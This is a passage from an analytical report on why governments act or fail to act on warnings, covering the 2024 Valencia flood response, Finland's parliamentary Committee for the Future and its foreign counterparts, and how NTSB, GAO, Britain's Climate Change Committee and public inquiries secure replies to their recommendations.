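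The University of Valencia had acted on the same forecasts the evening before, cancelling that day's classes. The regional emergency committee did not meet until 17:00. Carlos Mazón, then the region's president, was at a long lunch that afternoon and joined the committee only after the message had gone out.

The regional government blamed other agencies. It said that the weather agency had expected the storm to move away by early evening, and that the river authority had sent no alert about the Poyo ravine, the source of the worst flooding, for about two and a half hours before 18:43. The authority replied that its measurements were online throughout. The rain was also extraordinary, as about 770 mm fell in a day at the town of Turís. These points could excuse a failure to predict which streets would flood, but they are a weaker excuse for sending no message about a red warning that was already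 public.

The criminal investigation centres on Salomé Pradas, the regional minister in charge of emergencies, and her deputy Emilio Argüeso. In September 2026 the investigating judge extended it by six months, according to El Plural's *La jueza de la DANA prorroga seis meses más la instrucción* (2026). El Plural's *La jueza de la DANA señala a Pradas y Argüeso* (2026) reports that in October she found, in a ruling that is not a verdict, that deaths could have been avoided if the two had done their jobs.

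Mazón is a party to the case but not a suspect, according to Marco's *Dos años después de la dana, la jueza acorrala a la Generalitat* (2026). He is still a member of the regional parliament, so only a higher court can investigate him, and it refused to in March 2026. *La jutgessa sosté que la "tesi exculpatòria" de Mazón inculpa Pradas* (Diari La Veu, 2026) reports that the judge believes his defence incriminates Pradas. Prosecutors are separately considering whether he gave false testimony to the national parliament, according to *La Fiscalía estudia si Mazón cometió un delito de falso testimonio* (El Plural, 2026).

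Valencia's record on long-range foresight is mixed. After a flood in 1957 killed at least 81 people, Spain dug a new channel to carry the river Turia around the city, and the channel kept the city centre dry in 2024. Engineers designed flood works for the Poyo ravine in the 2000s, but successive governments built little of them.

### Would a trigger and a named person have changed the outcome?

The mayor of New Orleans, the head of the Ahr district and Valencia's regional minister already had the authority to act. That was not enough, because no rule required them to give a specific order by a set time once a given forecast arrived. Each could therefore wait for better information while the time to act ran out. The Ahr and Valencia also needed a deputy who could give the order when the person in charge was absent or unsure.

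A trigger would probably have helped most in Valencia. If a red warning had automatically led to a phone message by midday, people would have had hours to move upstairs or stay at home, with little expense or disruption. The region has sent such messages for later red warnings, including in September 2025, so the technology was not the obstacle.

On the Ahr, a trigger would probably have saved some lives, especially downstream, where the wave arrived latest. An order at 15:26 to clear the mapped flood zone would have given the care home in Sinzig more than ten hours to evacuate. But a trigger would cause false alarms. If two out of three red warnings were wrong, a trigger set at the 20-year flood would go off about once every seven years. That seems acceptable for a care home or a campsite, but residents of a whole valley might start to ignore the orders. The order at 15:26 would also have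 covered too small an area, because the maps were based on a record that began in 1946.

In New Orleans, a trigger could have brought the evacuation order forward by a day, which would have helped people with cars. The 100,000 people without transport would still have needed buses and drivers hired months earlier.

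## Parliamentary committees for the future

A parliamentary futures committee looks decades ahead and, unlike officials responding to a flood, cannot give orders, so its influence depends on persuading people who can. The oldest, Finland's Committee for the Future, is also by far the most closely studied.

### How the Finnish committee began

The committee exists mainly because of two members of parliament who had taught at the Helsinki University of Technology, the conservative Martti Tiuri and the Green Eero Paloheimo. According to *The Model for Parliaments in the Future* (Arter, 2000), Paloheimo entered parliament in 1987 because he thought politics was too short-sighted, and then spent five years lobbying his colleagues. By 1992, 167 of the 200 members had signed his proposal for a constitutional amendment requiring every new government to present its long-term plans.

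The Finnish parliament's constitutional committee objected that governments do not normally report on plans beyond their own term of office. Parliament settled for a resolution asking for one report per term, and in October 1993 it created a temporary committee to reply to the first report. The timing helped, because Finland was in its worst recession, the neighbouring Soviet Union had collapsed, and the government had just applied to join the EU.

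Many members still thought that ordinary committees could consider the future as part of their normal work, and they distrusted a committee with no laws to examine. In December 1999 the constitutional committee voted 13 to 4 against making the future committee permanent. Parliament made it permanent anyway, by 96 votes to 73.

### Replies, resolutions and studies

The Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future has 17 members, and its counterpart in the government is the prime minister (Parliament of Finland, *Committee for the Future*). It does not scrutinise bills or the budget. Koskimaa and Raunio's *Encouraging a longer time horizon* (2020) counted 82 statements the committee sent to other committees between 2000 and 2018, only one of which dealt with legislation. The committee had four clerks and about €70,000 a year for research.

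The committee's main task is to reply to the government's Report on the Future. The government chooses the theme and usually publishes the report around the middle of the four-year term. The committee then hears dozens of experts, mostly academics, and writes a reply of about the same length, which can include resolutions. Once the full parliament approves the reply, the resolutions become instructions to the government, which must explain in its annual reports what it has done to carry them out. They stay in force after an election until the committee ends them.

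In principle, this means that the government has to respond to a Finnish warning and that someone outside the government keeps track of it. The findings of British pandemic exercises had neither safeguard. But many Finnish resolutions are so general that they fall to several ministries at once, so no single ministry is responsible for them even though they are tracked. In 2007 the prime minister's own office found them hard to carry out and monitor.

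The reply also tends to reach parliament at the end of the term, when members are busy and the government is about to leave. Parliament tried to improve the timing in 2026, when it responded to the Finnish Government's *Part 1 of the Government Report on the Future* (2025), published the previous September with scenarios up to 2045. The Parliament of Finland's decision, *Valtioneuvoston tulevaisuusselonteon ensimmäinen osa* (2026), requires governments to finish this kind of broad analysis about a year before an election, so that it can inform the next government's plans. The next election is due in April 2027, so the change mainly concerns the one after it.

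The committee also wanted the government to assess more systematically how likely each scenario is, according to the Parliament of Finland's *Punkt i protokollet PR 56/2026 rd* (2026). This is sensible because a minister cannot judge whether a precaution is worthwhile without an estimate of how likely the scenario is.

Members put most of their effort into studies on subjects they choose themselves. They published 76 between 2000 and 2018, on topics from nanotechnology to local democracy, and more than a third were well over 100 pages long. Koskimaa and Raunio's interviewees said that few people in parliament had time to read the studies. Members also sit on at least one ordinary committee, which usually takes more of their time. According to the minutes of the Committee for the Future (2026), only four members were present at roll call for a hearing on 25 February 2026 about the government's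 report. That was too few for a quorum, though ten attended at least part of the hearing.

### Do members talk more about the future?

Hanretty and Koskimaa (2025), in *A More Future-Oriented Legislature*, tested whether serving on the committee changes how much politicians talk about the future. They compared the same politicians' speeches in the full parliament before, during and after their service. Committee members said roughly one more future-focused sentence in every 300 than non-members did. The effect was statistically significant, but they call it modest.

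Politicians who join a futures committee probably care more about the future to begin with. Comparing each politician with themselves over time removes lasting differences of this kind, but it cannot fully rule out that someone became interested in, say, climate policy and joined the committee for that reason.

One extra sentence in 300 is probably a small increase over the normal amount of talk about the future. *Legislators talk less about the future as they age* measured that talk in four other parliaments, including the British one. Researchers coded a sample of sentences by hand and trained a computer program to code the rest. PoliticsHome reports that 13% of sentences spoken in the House of Commons since the 1940s were about the future. If Finnish MPs talk about the future as often, 300 sentences would normally include 39 about it, and committee membership would raise that to 40, a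 difference listeners wouldn't notice.

Some of the extra sentences may come from debates on the committee's own subjects. When parliament debated the future of work in March 2000, at the committee's request, over 60% of the speakers were committee members, according to Arter. Those sentences would still be an effect of having a committee, but they would not show that its members think further ahead when they discuss taxes or hospitals.

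Speeches, like citations of the British flood study, are evidence only for the lowest steps of uptake. A sentence about the future can also concern the near term, such as a promise to cut taxes next year. Speeches also don't show any influence members have in private, such as when ministry officials change a plan after reading one of the committee's studies. The study of speeches therefore supports only the conclusion that the committee slightly changes what its members say in public.

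### Influence through networks, scrutiny and the public

Interviews are better suited to finding indirect influence. *Political Institutions and Long-Term Policymaking* (Koskimaa and Raunio, 2024) draws on 18 interviews with people from the committee, the parliamentary administration and the prime minister's office, and describes three ways the committee could affect policy.

First, the committee brings more people into foresight. Researchers, businesses and campaign groups can work with it without taking sides between government and opposition, and it gives them a reason to continue that work after an election. One interviewee contrasted this with Sweden, where new governments have usually stopped their predecessors' foresight projects. Second, the government has to publish its long-term thinking and hear parliament's criticism of it. The committee has also pressed ministries to do more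 foresight, and they now publish reviews of future problems before each election, in time for the negotiations over a new government's programme. Third, the committee consults the public much more than other Finnish committees, which meet behind closed doors. In 2013, for instance, it asked citizens online for ideas about a law on off-road traffic.

These are mostly effects on how Finland does foresight. Koskimaa and Raunio concede that the committee's direct effects on policy have been "selective at best" and are hard to separate from the influence of others in the network.

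Their earlier article is more specific. Its interviewees named studies on welfare reform, digital education and population change whose ideas later appeared in government programmes. Appearing in a programme counts as acceptance in words, the second step of uptake. But 13 of the 14 interviewees were either senior parliamentary officials or politicians who had served on the committee. Only one worked for the government, which would have had to act on the ideas.

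Interviewees also pointed to the committee's former members. Four of the six prime ministers appointed between 2000 and the time of the study had served on it, although only 17 of parliament's 200 members sit on it at a time. One of them, Jyrki Katainen, said that his two terms there had significantly affected his political priorities, but he was speaking at the committee's 25th anniversary ball, where praise is expected. Katainen joined in his twenties, and ambitious young politicians may have chosen the committee or been put there by their parties. Serving on it may not have had much effect on what they did in office.

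### What happened to particular warnings

In 2011 the Committee for the Future chose seven subjects for the coming term, including radical technologies and "black swans", which are surprising events with large consequences. It held a writing competition on black swans that anyone could enter, and its *Black Swans. What Will Change the World Next?* (2013) contains a selection of the 132 entries. The competition may have been a good way to get people to think about unlikely events, but it was a poor way to warn a ministry, which needs to know how likely an event is and what it could do about it.

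A warning about automation was closer to a ministry's work. In a report on sustainable growth, the Committee for the Future (2014) wrote that knowledge work, automation and the virtual economy were changing employment and that whole industries would disappear. Its example was WhatsApp, which handled 50 billion messages with a staff of 50. Members wanted the government to remove obstacles to new jobs and to spend more on training, rehabilitation and incentives such as wage subsidies. They also thought Finland would take the lead sooner if it adopted new technology faster.

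Juha Sipilä, a committee member from 2011 to 2014, became prime minister in 2015. His government devoted both parts of its Report on the Future, in 2017 and 2018, to changes in work. In 2017 the economy ministry also started a national AI programme with the declared aim of making Finland a leading country in applying AI. The warning had therefore reached the second step of uptake, and the ministry did some work on the subject.

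It is much less clear that the committee caused this. Many governments wrote AI strategies in those years, and Finland already had wage subsidies in 2014. The ministry's programme also fits the committee's encouragement better than its warning, since a government that wants economic growth needs little persuasion to promote a new technology. In its warning, the committee did not specify which industries would disappear or when, so officials could not have worked out how many people to retrain. Employment in Finland was higher in 2019 than in 2014. That does not prove the warning wrong, but it would have made an expensive response hard to defend.

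The committee took an early interest in AI. In April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT was released, it invited two characters created with the language model GPT-3 to a meeting to discuss the United Nations' development goals. The meeting gave politicians a direct look at a technology that few people then knew, but a ministry can do little with such a demonstration unless somebody also recommends a measure.

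A few weeks after the Finnish government declared a state of emergency over Covid, the committee asked researchers at the University of Turku whether existing foresight work had anticipated the danger. In *Tulevaisuustiedon lähteillä*, Ahvenharju, Pouru-Mikkola and colleagues (2021) examined 20 major foresight reports from 2011 to 2020. Nine, including Finland's national risk assessment, mentioned a pandemic. The committee also asked about data theft, because criminals had stolen patient records from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company. Five reports mentioned malicious data breaches, though only two dealt specifically with data theft.

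These warnings appeared among many others. The report that covered both dangers most fully, from an EU-funded project, gave three pages to each of 44 warnings. A minister who read it in 2011 would have had no obvious reason to start with the one about infectious disease.

Finland had masks in storage when Covid arrived, although some were old. The National Emergency Supply Agency kept them. It has a legal duty to maintain reserves and a dedicated fund that receives a levy on energy. Parliament's Committee for the Future had no such duty or fund.

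The best example of an idea moving from a future report into law is Finland's climate target. In its 2009 report, the government proposed cutting emissions by at least 80% by 2050, and parliament made that target law in 2015. EU leaders endorsed similar cuts for rich countries in the same month as the Finnish report, so Finland might well have adopted the target without the report. The proposal also came from the government, and the committee only replied to it. Still, the government wrote long-term reports because parliament had demanded them since 1992, and the committee's supporters can fairly claim some credit for that.

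### Futures committees in other countries

By 2023, ten parliaments had a futures committee or a similar research centre, and three more had tried something similar and ended it. Koskimaa and Raunio's *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures* (2023) compares them. The table shows the three that ended and five of the ten still running.

| Country | Form | Started | Role in lawmaking | State in 2023 |
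|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | One commissioner | 2001 | Could recommend laws and delay bills | Abolished |
| Hungary | One ombudsman | 2008 | Could investigate and potentially delay decisions | Merged into another office in 2012 |
| Argentina | Senate commission | 2019 | Advice | Closed within months |
| Finland | 17 members | 1993 | Replies and resolutions | Permanent |
| Chile | 5 senators | 2012 | Helps shape laws | Running |
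| Iceland | 11 members | 2018 | Advice on request | Running, for one parliamentary term |
| Lithuania | 19 members | 2020 | Proposals to parliament | Running |
| Uruguay | 15 members from both chambers | 2021 | Annual report | Running |

Israel's Commission for Future Generations had far more formal power than any other body in the table, except perhaps Hungary's. Its head, the judge Shlomo Shoham, could attend committee meetings and comment on almost everything except defence and foreign policy. He could also delay bills that neglected future generations. Senior members of parliament resented this, and the government rejected some of his recommendations. The commission also depended on one politician, Tommy Lapid, who had led the effort to create it. Lapid left politics in 2006, Shoham's five-year term ended, and nobody appointed a successor. Parliament formally abolished the commission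 in 2010.

Hungary's ombudsman, Sándor Fülöp, similarly divided members over the economic cost of his interventions, and lost support after the party Fidesz won a landslide in 2010. Koskimaa and Raunio conclude that influence makes such bodies less likely to survive. A futures committee exists only as long as members of parliament want it, and a strong one threatens other committees, parties and ministers. Germany's parliament twice rejected a futures committee because established committees feared a "supercommittee". The Finnish committee threatens nobody, and Koskimaa and Raunio suggest that one could see it as a "harmless sideshow".

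This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Only three of the 13 bodies failed, and half of the ten survivors were at most five years old in 2023. The two powerful bodies that failed each centred on one person and lacked broad support among the parties. Either problem could have ended a weaker body too. The third body that failed, Argentina's commission, closed when the government changed, even though it was purely advisory and had not finished its first report.

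Chile's committee is the best counterexample. According to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Proactive parliaments* (2025), it helped create a science ministry in 2018 and ensured that the law provided for a council to propose long-term national strategies. In 2021 Chile became the first country to protect brain activity, and data taken from it, in its constitution. Senators on the committee, led by Guido Girardi, had promoted the change after neuroscientists warned that new devices could read and perhaps alter what people think. Two years later the Supreme Court cited the amendment when it ordered the American company Emotiv to delete data that one of its headsets had recorded from Girardi's brain.

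That warning reached the fourth step of uptake, because a court enforced the new rule. It was also unusually easy to act on, because the amendment cost the state almost nothing and Chile had no large neurotechnology industry to oppose it. A companion bill with more detailed rules passed the Senate but stalled in the lower house. The committee continued after Girardi left the Senate in 2022, so it depends less on its founder than the Israeli commission did. In early 2025 it was reviewing a bill to create an independent agency for long-term foresight.

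The other three committees are closer to the Finnish model. Lithuania's worked with the government on a national strategy for 2050. Uruguay's meets universities and other outside advisers every month, and the law provides for an annual Day of the Future. Iceland's began in the prime minister's office and moved to parliament after the 2021 election. Government and opposition take turns chairing it. This should help it survive a change of government, but it was set up for a single term, so each new parliament has to decide whether to have one.

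### Is policy change the wrong measure?

Supporters of the Finnish committee say critics misjudge its purpose. Several people told Koskimaa and Raunio that it was meant to notice broad changes in society and make others aware of them, not to work like an ordinary legislative committee. Arter likewise describes it as a committee that helps set the agenda. There is a democratic argument for this limited role, because voters elect governments to decide policy, and a committee with a veto on behalf of people not yet born would be hard to hold to account. An idea may also take 15 years to become law, and by then few people remember where it came from.

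But the committee has also set itself a stricter standard. In its vision for 2011–2015, it wanted to be able to say that it had produced concrete proposals for the next government programmes, according to its *Tulevaisuusvaliokunnan vaalikauden 2011–2014 toiminnan yhteenveto* (2014). Its measurable effect on public debate has been modest so far. In Arter's survey, 82% of the members who answered thought they had succeeded in stimulating public debate, but that was about nine people assessing their own work. In *Resources are scant, but with the right tools we can tackle short-termism*, Oras Tynkkynen, a former Green member of parliament, credits the committee with educating a generation of policymakers, but admits that most Finns do not know what it does and asks whether it really has an impact.

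The strongest argument for Finland's Committee for the Future may be its low cost. Its research budget is little more than one cent per Finn a year, so even with staff and members' time added, a few better-informed ministers could justify the expense. But another country would be wrong to set up such a committee expecting it to get masks bought or dykes built.

Giving the committee a larger role in legislation would connect it to real decisions, but might also expose its members to the party discipline they are glad to escape. A smaller reform would be for Parliament to name one ministry and a deadline in each resolution, which the government is already obliged to answer. This would not require giving the committee any new powers.

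## Bodies whose recommendations government must answer

Finland's government must report each year on parliament's resolutions about the future, but many of the resolutions are too general to check. Other bodies make narrower recommendations under stricter rules. A duty to respond requires a government or agency to answer a recommendation, usually in public and by a deadline. If someone also records what happens afterwards, outsiders can count how often the government acts on recommendations.

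Two American bodies have long records of this kind. One is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent more of them. The other is GAO, the federal auditor that reviewed the American biological exercises. In Britain, the Climate Change Committee advises on cutting emissions and adapting to a warmer climate. British ministers also set up public inquiries after disasters and scandals, but nobody has to respond to the inquiries' recommendations.

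| | NTSB | GAO | Climate Change Committee | Public inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must reply | Transport secretary | Head of the agency | UK government | Nobody |
| Deadline | 90 days | 180 days | 15 October, unless ministers extend it | None |
| Form of reply | Yes, partly or no, with a timetable or reasons | Written statement to Congress and GAO | Document laid before Parliament | The government decides |
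| Who checks | NTSB | GAO, at least once a year | The committee, every one or two years | Usually the government itself |
| After a refusal | NTSB asks again, then tells Congress | Congress can legislate | Courts can enforce emissions law | Nothing |

### How the transportation board gets an answer

NTSB sends each recommendation to the organisation best able to act, which may be a regulator, an aircraft maker or a trade union. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, only the transport secretary, whose department regulates aviation, railways and cars, must reply within 90 days. NTSB asks everyone else to meet the same deadline, or to reply within 30 days if the matter is urgent. It publishes the recommendations and replies in a free database. The secretary must also report to Congress each year on unfinished work, missed deadlines and refusals involving airline safety recommendations.

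NTSB's staff assess each reply, and its board members approve the assessment. A recommendation stays "open" until the recipient has finished the work, so a promise does not count as success. If the recipient disagrees or moves too slowly, NTSB can mark the response "unacceptable" and ask it to reconsider. When more discussion seems pointless, NTSB closes the recommendation as unacceptable. If a federal transport agency or the Coast Guard refused, NTSB also explains the case to Congress. It has no further powers, and NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* tells recipients that "we can only make recommendations."

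### How often do recipients act?

NTSB has closed as acceptable 82% of the more than 15,600 recommendations it has made since 1967, according to its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*. This is the usual figure, but it includes decades of old cases that recipients have had plenty of time to settle.

*Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations* (Roggow, 2025) examined all 187 NTSB aviation recommendations from 2015 to 2019. By the end of January 2025, the NTSB had closed 80 (43%) as acceptable and 29 (16%) as unacceptable. Another 69 (37%) were still open, and the other nine had lapsed or been reconsidered by the NTSB. The NTSB was satisfied with what the recipient was doing or planning on 55 of the open recommendations. The share closed as acceptable will rise to 72% if all 55 succeed, and to only 80% if every open recommendation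 does. The closed recommendations took an average of 1,381 days, or nearly four years.

Annual figures can look much better. In 2025 NTSB closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, a success rate of 90%, according to NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. This rate excludes open recommendations, so an agency that resists for years without a final refusal does not lower it. At the end of the year, NTSB considered the responses of federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard to 197 open recommendations unacceptable. The road safety regulator had 62 of these, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) 60 and the rail regulator 38.

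The NTSB web page *Safety Recommendations* gives 67 acceptable closures for 2025 instead of 113. The most likely reason is that a recommendation sent to several organisations can be counted several times in the larger figure.

In 2018, the FAA banned open-door passenger flights with harnesses that people could not quickly release, just three days after an urgent NTSB recommendation. But it did not require charter and air taxi operators to adopt formal safety management until 2024, after the NTSB had repeated that recommendation seven times. As of January 2025, the FAA still had not required these operators to install flight data recorders.

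Some refusals may be reasonable, because the FAA generally has to show that the benefits of a major rule justify its costs, while the NTSB does not. But others look mistaken in hindsight. InvestigateTV's news investigation *Up in the Air* found that nearly 25% of recommendations to the FAA since 2000 had ended in unacceptable action or in a new recommendation after another crash.

### The collision over Washington

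In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB made urgent recommendations that March, and the transport secretary acted on them immediately. The NTSB finished its investigation in January 2026 with 50 recommendations. Six months later, its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the country was "no closer today to addressing many of the serious safety gaps".

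After the House and Senate each passed a bill, they spent months negotiating the differences. In December 2026 the leaders of the main transport committees announced a compromise, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026). It would require aircraft in crowded airspace to carry equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are, except on special high-security missions. The NTSB had urged wider use of such equipment for well over a decade, and Homendy believes it would have prevented the collision. The secretary's duty to reply could not settle the matter, because it does not bind Congress or the army. The victims' families lobbied hard for the bill, and their pressure may have had more effect than any deadline.

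### Following up audits for Congress

GAO checks on its recommendations at least once a year, publishes their status, and asks agencies for documents showing that they have done the work. It cannot compel an agency that refuses, but the agency must also answer to the congressional committees that control its budget and often requested the audit. In the 2025 fiscal year, 96% of GAO's work came from requests or instructions by Congress, according to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report 2025*. Congress also sometimes writes a recommendation into law.

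To measure uptake, GAO calculates the share of one year's recommendations that agencies have implemented several years later. This is better than counting closed recommendations, because slow cases count as failures. The latest result is 77%, against a target of 80%. GAO had just lengthened the period from four years to five, saying that problems now take longer to solve. A longer period can only raise the figure, so comparing the latest result with earlier ones would make agencies' performance look better than it is.

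Implementation rates also vary widely around the average. Agencies had implemented about 84% of more than 4,000 cybersecurity recommendations made since 2010. Of GAO's 484 recommendations on Covid since 2020, agencies and Congress had implemented only "over half" by March 2025. The comparison is not quite fair, because agencies had up to 15 years to act on the cybersecurity recommendations. Still, GAO says the unfinished Covid work would help the country prepare for future emergencies, the kind of work that the British readiness board also left undone.

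Congress has no duty to reply to GAO. Of more than 1,150 recommendations to Congress since 2000, nearly a quarter were unresolved in April 2026, according to FedManager's *GAO*, a news item for federal managers. The agencies' record is similar, but comparing the two is a poor test of whether the duty makes a difference, because GAO can close a recommendation that nobody carried out and Congress has had up to 26 years to act instead of five. Congress addressed a January 2008 recommendation on the approval of Medicaid projects in July 2025, according to GAO's *Recommendations for Congress* (2026).

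### Why high rates can mislead

As with the Cygnus lessons, a simple count of recommendations gives small and large tasks equal weight. In 2022 a seaplane crashed in Washington state, killing all ten people on board, after part of its controls came apart because a small lock ring was missing. The NTSB asked the manufacturer to make the ring a single-use part, warn operators about unapproved seals and clarify the maintenance manual, and the manufacturer did all three. These changes were cheap and may save lives, but each counts as much as new equipment for thousands of aircraft. GAO's recommendations can be smaller still. In *Government Performance Management*, GAO asked four agencies to write down their procedures for strategic reviews, and all four agreed.

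Suppose a body makes 90 small recommendations and 10 large ones, each worth 20 times as much as a small one. If the government carries out only the small ones, the body can report a 90% success rate, although the public gets only 31% of the benefit. The financial benefits GAO reports are similarly uneven. It credits its work with $62.7 billion of benefits in the 2025 fiscal year, and four of the examples it gives add up to about $41 billion.

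A body with an 80% target also has a reason to recommend what it expects government to accept. There is little direct evidence that either body does this, and NTSB's repeated recommendations for flight recorders suggest it is willing to make unpopular ones. Choice of subject is probably a bigger problem. Most GAO audits begin because a member or committee of Congress already cares about the subject. Of the 187 recommendations Roggow studied, 160 followed real accidents or incidents, when investigators knew what had gone wrong and often had the public's attention. Neither rate is a good guide to how a government would treat a warning about something that has never happened.

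### Emissions and adaptation in Britain

The Climate Change Act 2008 created the Climate Change Committee to advise on cutting emissions and adapting to climate change, and it placed different legal duties on government for each. The committee recommends carbon budgets, legally binding limits on Britain's total emissions over five years. Parliament approves these budgets about 12 years ahead, and ministers must explain why if they choose a different level from the one the committee recommended. For adaptation, which means preparing for effects such as floods and heatwaves, the Act requires a risk assessment and a programme every five years but lets ministers set the objectives.

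The government must reply to the committee's progress reports on both subjects. The UK Government's *Government response to the Climate Change Committee* (2025), for example, answers the 2025 emissions report, which contained 43 recommendations to the UK government. Because this duty covers both subjects, the comparison is better evidence about binding targets than about the duty itself.

The record on emissions is clearly better. Emissions are about half what they were in 1990. They fell by 1.8% in 2025, and Britain is on track to meet its fourth and fifth carbon budgets, which run to 2032, according to *Climate Change Committee urges faster electrification in latest progress report* (2026) by Zemo, a British clean transport group. Zemo also reports that Parliament has approved the seventh budget, which requires a cut of about 87% by around 2040. But in its 2026 report the committee sees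 "significant risks" to later targets unless cars, heating and industry switch to electricity faster, according to Carbon Brief's *CCC* (2026).

The committee's 2025 adaptation report assessed 46 outcomes and did not rate delivery as good for any of them. The committee reviews adaptation only every two years, so the next adaptation report is due in 2027.

Court rulings suggest that the binding targets matter. In 2022 and 2024 the High Court found the government's plans for meeting its carbon budgets unlawful, and ministers had to write new ones. But in October 2024 it rejected a challenge to the adaptation programme. A judge can compare a plan with a number fixed in law much more easily than with an objective ministers chose themselves.

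But there are other explanations. A country's emissions add up to a single figure, while adaptation ranges from sewers to hospital wards and has no obvious total. Cutting emissions also creates industries that lobby for further cuts. Much of the fall in British emissions came from replacing coal in a few dozen power stations, helped by cheaper wind power and a price on carbon, whereas adaptation depends on many departments, councils and property owners. The two ratings also use different scales, since one compares emissions with a legal limit and the other relies on the committee's judgement.

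Progress within the emissions programme suggests that results depend on how easy the changes are to make, as well as on the law. The same Act covers power stations, cars and home heating, but transport and buildings are now the hardest areas. Millions of households have to replace their cars and boilers, and a court can't make that happen by ordering a minister to act. Binding targets probably helped, but the difference between the two records is too large to credit to them alone.

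### Public inquiries

A British public inquiry can have great authority while it sits, but its chair usually loses all power on delivering the final report. Sir John Saunders, who chaired the Manchester Arena bombing inquiry, tried to arrange public monitoring of his recommendations, and many people thought this went beyond his role, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Sir Brian Langstaff, who chaired the infected blood inquiry, kept his powers by keeping the inquiry open after its main report in 2024. He held more hearings on compensation and published a further report in 2025.

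Nobody knows what share of inquiry recommendations governments carry out. The Institute for Government, a think tank, found in 2017 that parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six of the 68 inquiries since 1990. The Thirlwall Inquiry, which is examining the murders of babies at a hospital in Chester, has since published an 850-page list of healthcare recommendations going back to 1967. *Public inquiries why recommendations too often go unheeded*, in Solicitors Journal, reports that few entries were marked green for implemented. Some participants argued that considerably more had been carried out, and the fact that this was still disputed after half a century shows how poor the records were.

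A House of Lords committee concluded that inquiries fail mainly because "there is no obligation on government to act" (Local Government Lawyer, *Peers criticise failure to follow up on public inquiry recommendations*). Two ministers partly conceded this in a December 2025 letter, writing that recommendations had too often been "made and accepted, but not implemented" (summarised in Beyond the Vote, 2025).

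The government has started to keep better records of inquiry recommendations, as it promised in its response to the inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017. According to a letter from a minister (Dixon, 2026), the government opened the first public dashboards in July 2025, updates them every quarter and plans to cover all inquiries from 2024 onwards. The UK Government's *Annual Report February 2026* (2026) on Grenfell names the department and person responsible for each unfinished government task. The UK Government's *Fuller Inquiry Recommendations Dashboard* (2026) records separately whether the government has accepted each recommendation and whether it has carried it out.

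These are improvements, but the government still assesses its own work, and the system does not cover earlier inquiries. The UK Government's *Progress report May 2026* (2026) also warns that deadlines can change. If an institution has not published a response, the Covid-19 Inquiry sends it up to three letters and then asks for its reasons. This is probably as close as an inquiry can get to a duty to respond without a change in the law.

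### What a deadline for a reply can do

A duty to respond mainly makes it harder for a government to let a recommendation lapse without explanation. After Exercise Alice in 2016, British health officials never assigned anyone to compare quarantine with self-isolation. Under the NTSB's rules, the health department would have had 90 days to accept the task and set a date, or to refuse and say why. If it had then done nothing, anyone could have found the unfinished task in a public database long before 2020. This system takes little work to run. In 2025 the NTSB's recommendations staff reviewed 132 replies and followed up 138 times by email or phone.

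There is only weak evidence that the duty to respond causes agencies to act rather than just improve their paperwork. Nobody has compared similar recommendations with and without the duty, and both American bodies have other advantages, including expert staff, independence and the attention of Congress. Agencies can also learn to write replies that commit them to very little. For example, the British government can label a recommendation "accepted in principle" without committing to much.

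A deadline for a reply is most useful when the task is small and one organisation can do it, as with the quarantine comparison. A deadline would have helped less with the lack of extra capacity in social care that Exercise Cygnus had shown. A health secretary who had to answer that finding within 90 days could have accepted it fully and still not had the money or staff to add the capacity.

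## Which institutional features went with action

The cases so far differ in who received the warning, who had to act and who paid. Comparing them may show which differences mattered, but researchers have rarely tried. The Government Office for Science drew on case studies of eight countries and found only "a limited evidence base on the impact of foresight work". Most of the case studies available cover single projects or units rather than whole governments.

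### Eight British foresight projects

In one of the few direct comparisons, Dunleavy and colleagues studied eight projects that the British Foresight programme finished between 2002 and 2007, including the flood study, and ranked them by their influence as of spring 2008. They carried out about 50 interviews, surveyed professionals online, and counted references to each project in the press and on websites.

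| Influence | Project | What followed in government or research |
|---|---|---|
| Major in most sectors | *Tackling Obesities* (2007) | National strategy, larger health department team |
| Major in most sectors | *Future Flooding* (2004) | National strategy, planning rules, more money |
| Major but uneven | *Infectious Diseases* (2006) | Joint work on a handheld test for plant and animal diseases |
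| Major but uneven | *Brain Science, Addiction and Drugs* (2005) | Many references, few specific effects |
| Moderate | *Cognitive Systems* (2002) | New research programmes |
| Moderate | *Intelligent Infrastructure* (2006) | Use in transport planning, which the reviewers could not confirm |
| Moderate | *Cyber Trust and Crime Prevention* (2004) | New research programmes |
| Low or uncertain | *Exploiting the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (2004) | Little follow-up |

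The two leading studies each came out shortly before a major government strategy on the same subject. The obesity study preceded its strategy by only three months, and some of its lead researchers helped run the panels that oversaw the strategy. Departments also took over the flood, obesity and infectious disease studies and continued the work. One interviewee said that follow-up of the spectrum study had mostly "fallen between the boards".

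Clear questions helped too. When the question was vague, project teams commissioned scientific reviews that did not fit together. One lead researcher admitted that reviews from about 15 experts had played little or no part in the final report.

Researchers also valued the backing of the government's chief scientific adviser, which helped them get access to ministries. But he backed all eight projects to some degree, so his support can help explain the ranking only if he backed some more strongly than others. He may well have done so, since Penning-Rowsell and colleagues think the flood study was his top priority.

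The ranking partly compares warnings with other kinds of study. This makes the flood and spectrum studies an imperfect comparison, even though the same programme published both in April 2004 and they ended up at opposite ends of the ranking. The spectrum study looked for ways to exploit new technology, so no department faced a disaster if it did nothing. *Cognitive Systems*, which brought together brain research and computer science, was not really a warning either.

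It also measures influence much better than outcomes. Dunleavy and colleagues put the obesity study at the top only seven months after its publication. By then the health department had built an obesity team of 30 to 50 people, and a new national observatory was receiving £784,000 a year. But the share of adults in England with obesity rose from about 24% in 2007 to nearly 30% by the early 2020s. The share might have risen further without the study, but the study's influence on strategy did not solve the problem.

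Some of the experts interviewed in 2008 had expected this. The study called for changes throughout society, but the work went to a single department, which they thought gave public health a low priority. Giving a warning an owner can keep it on the government's agenda while still limiting the response to what one department can do.

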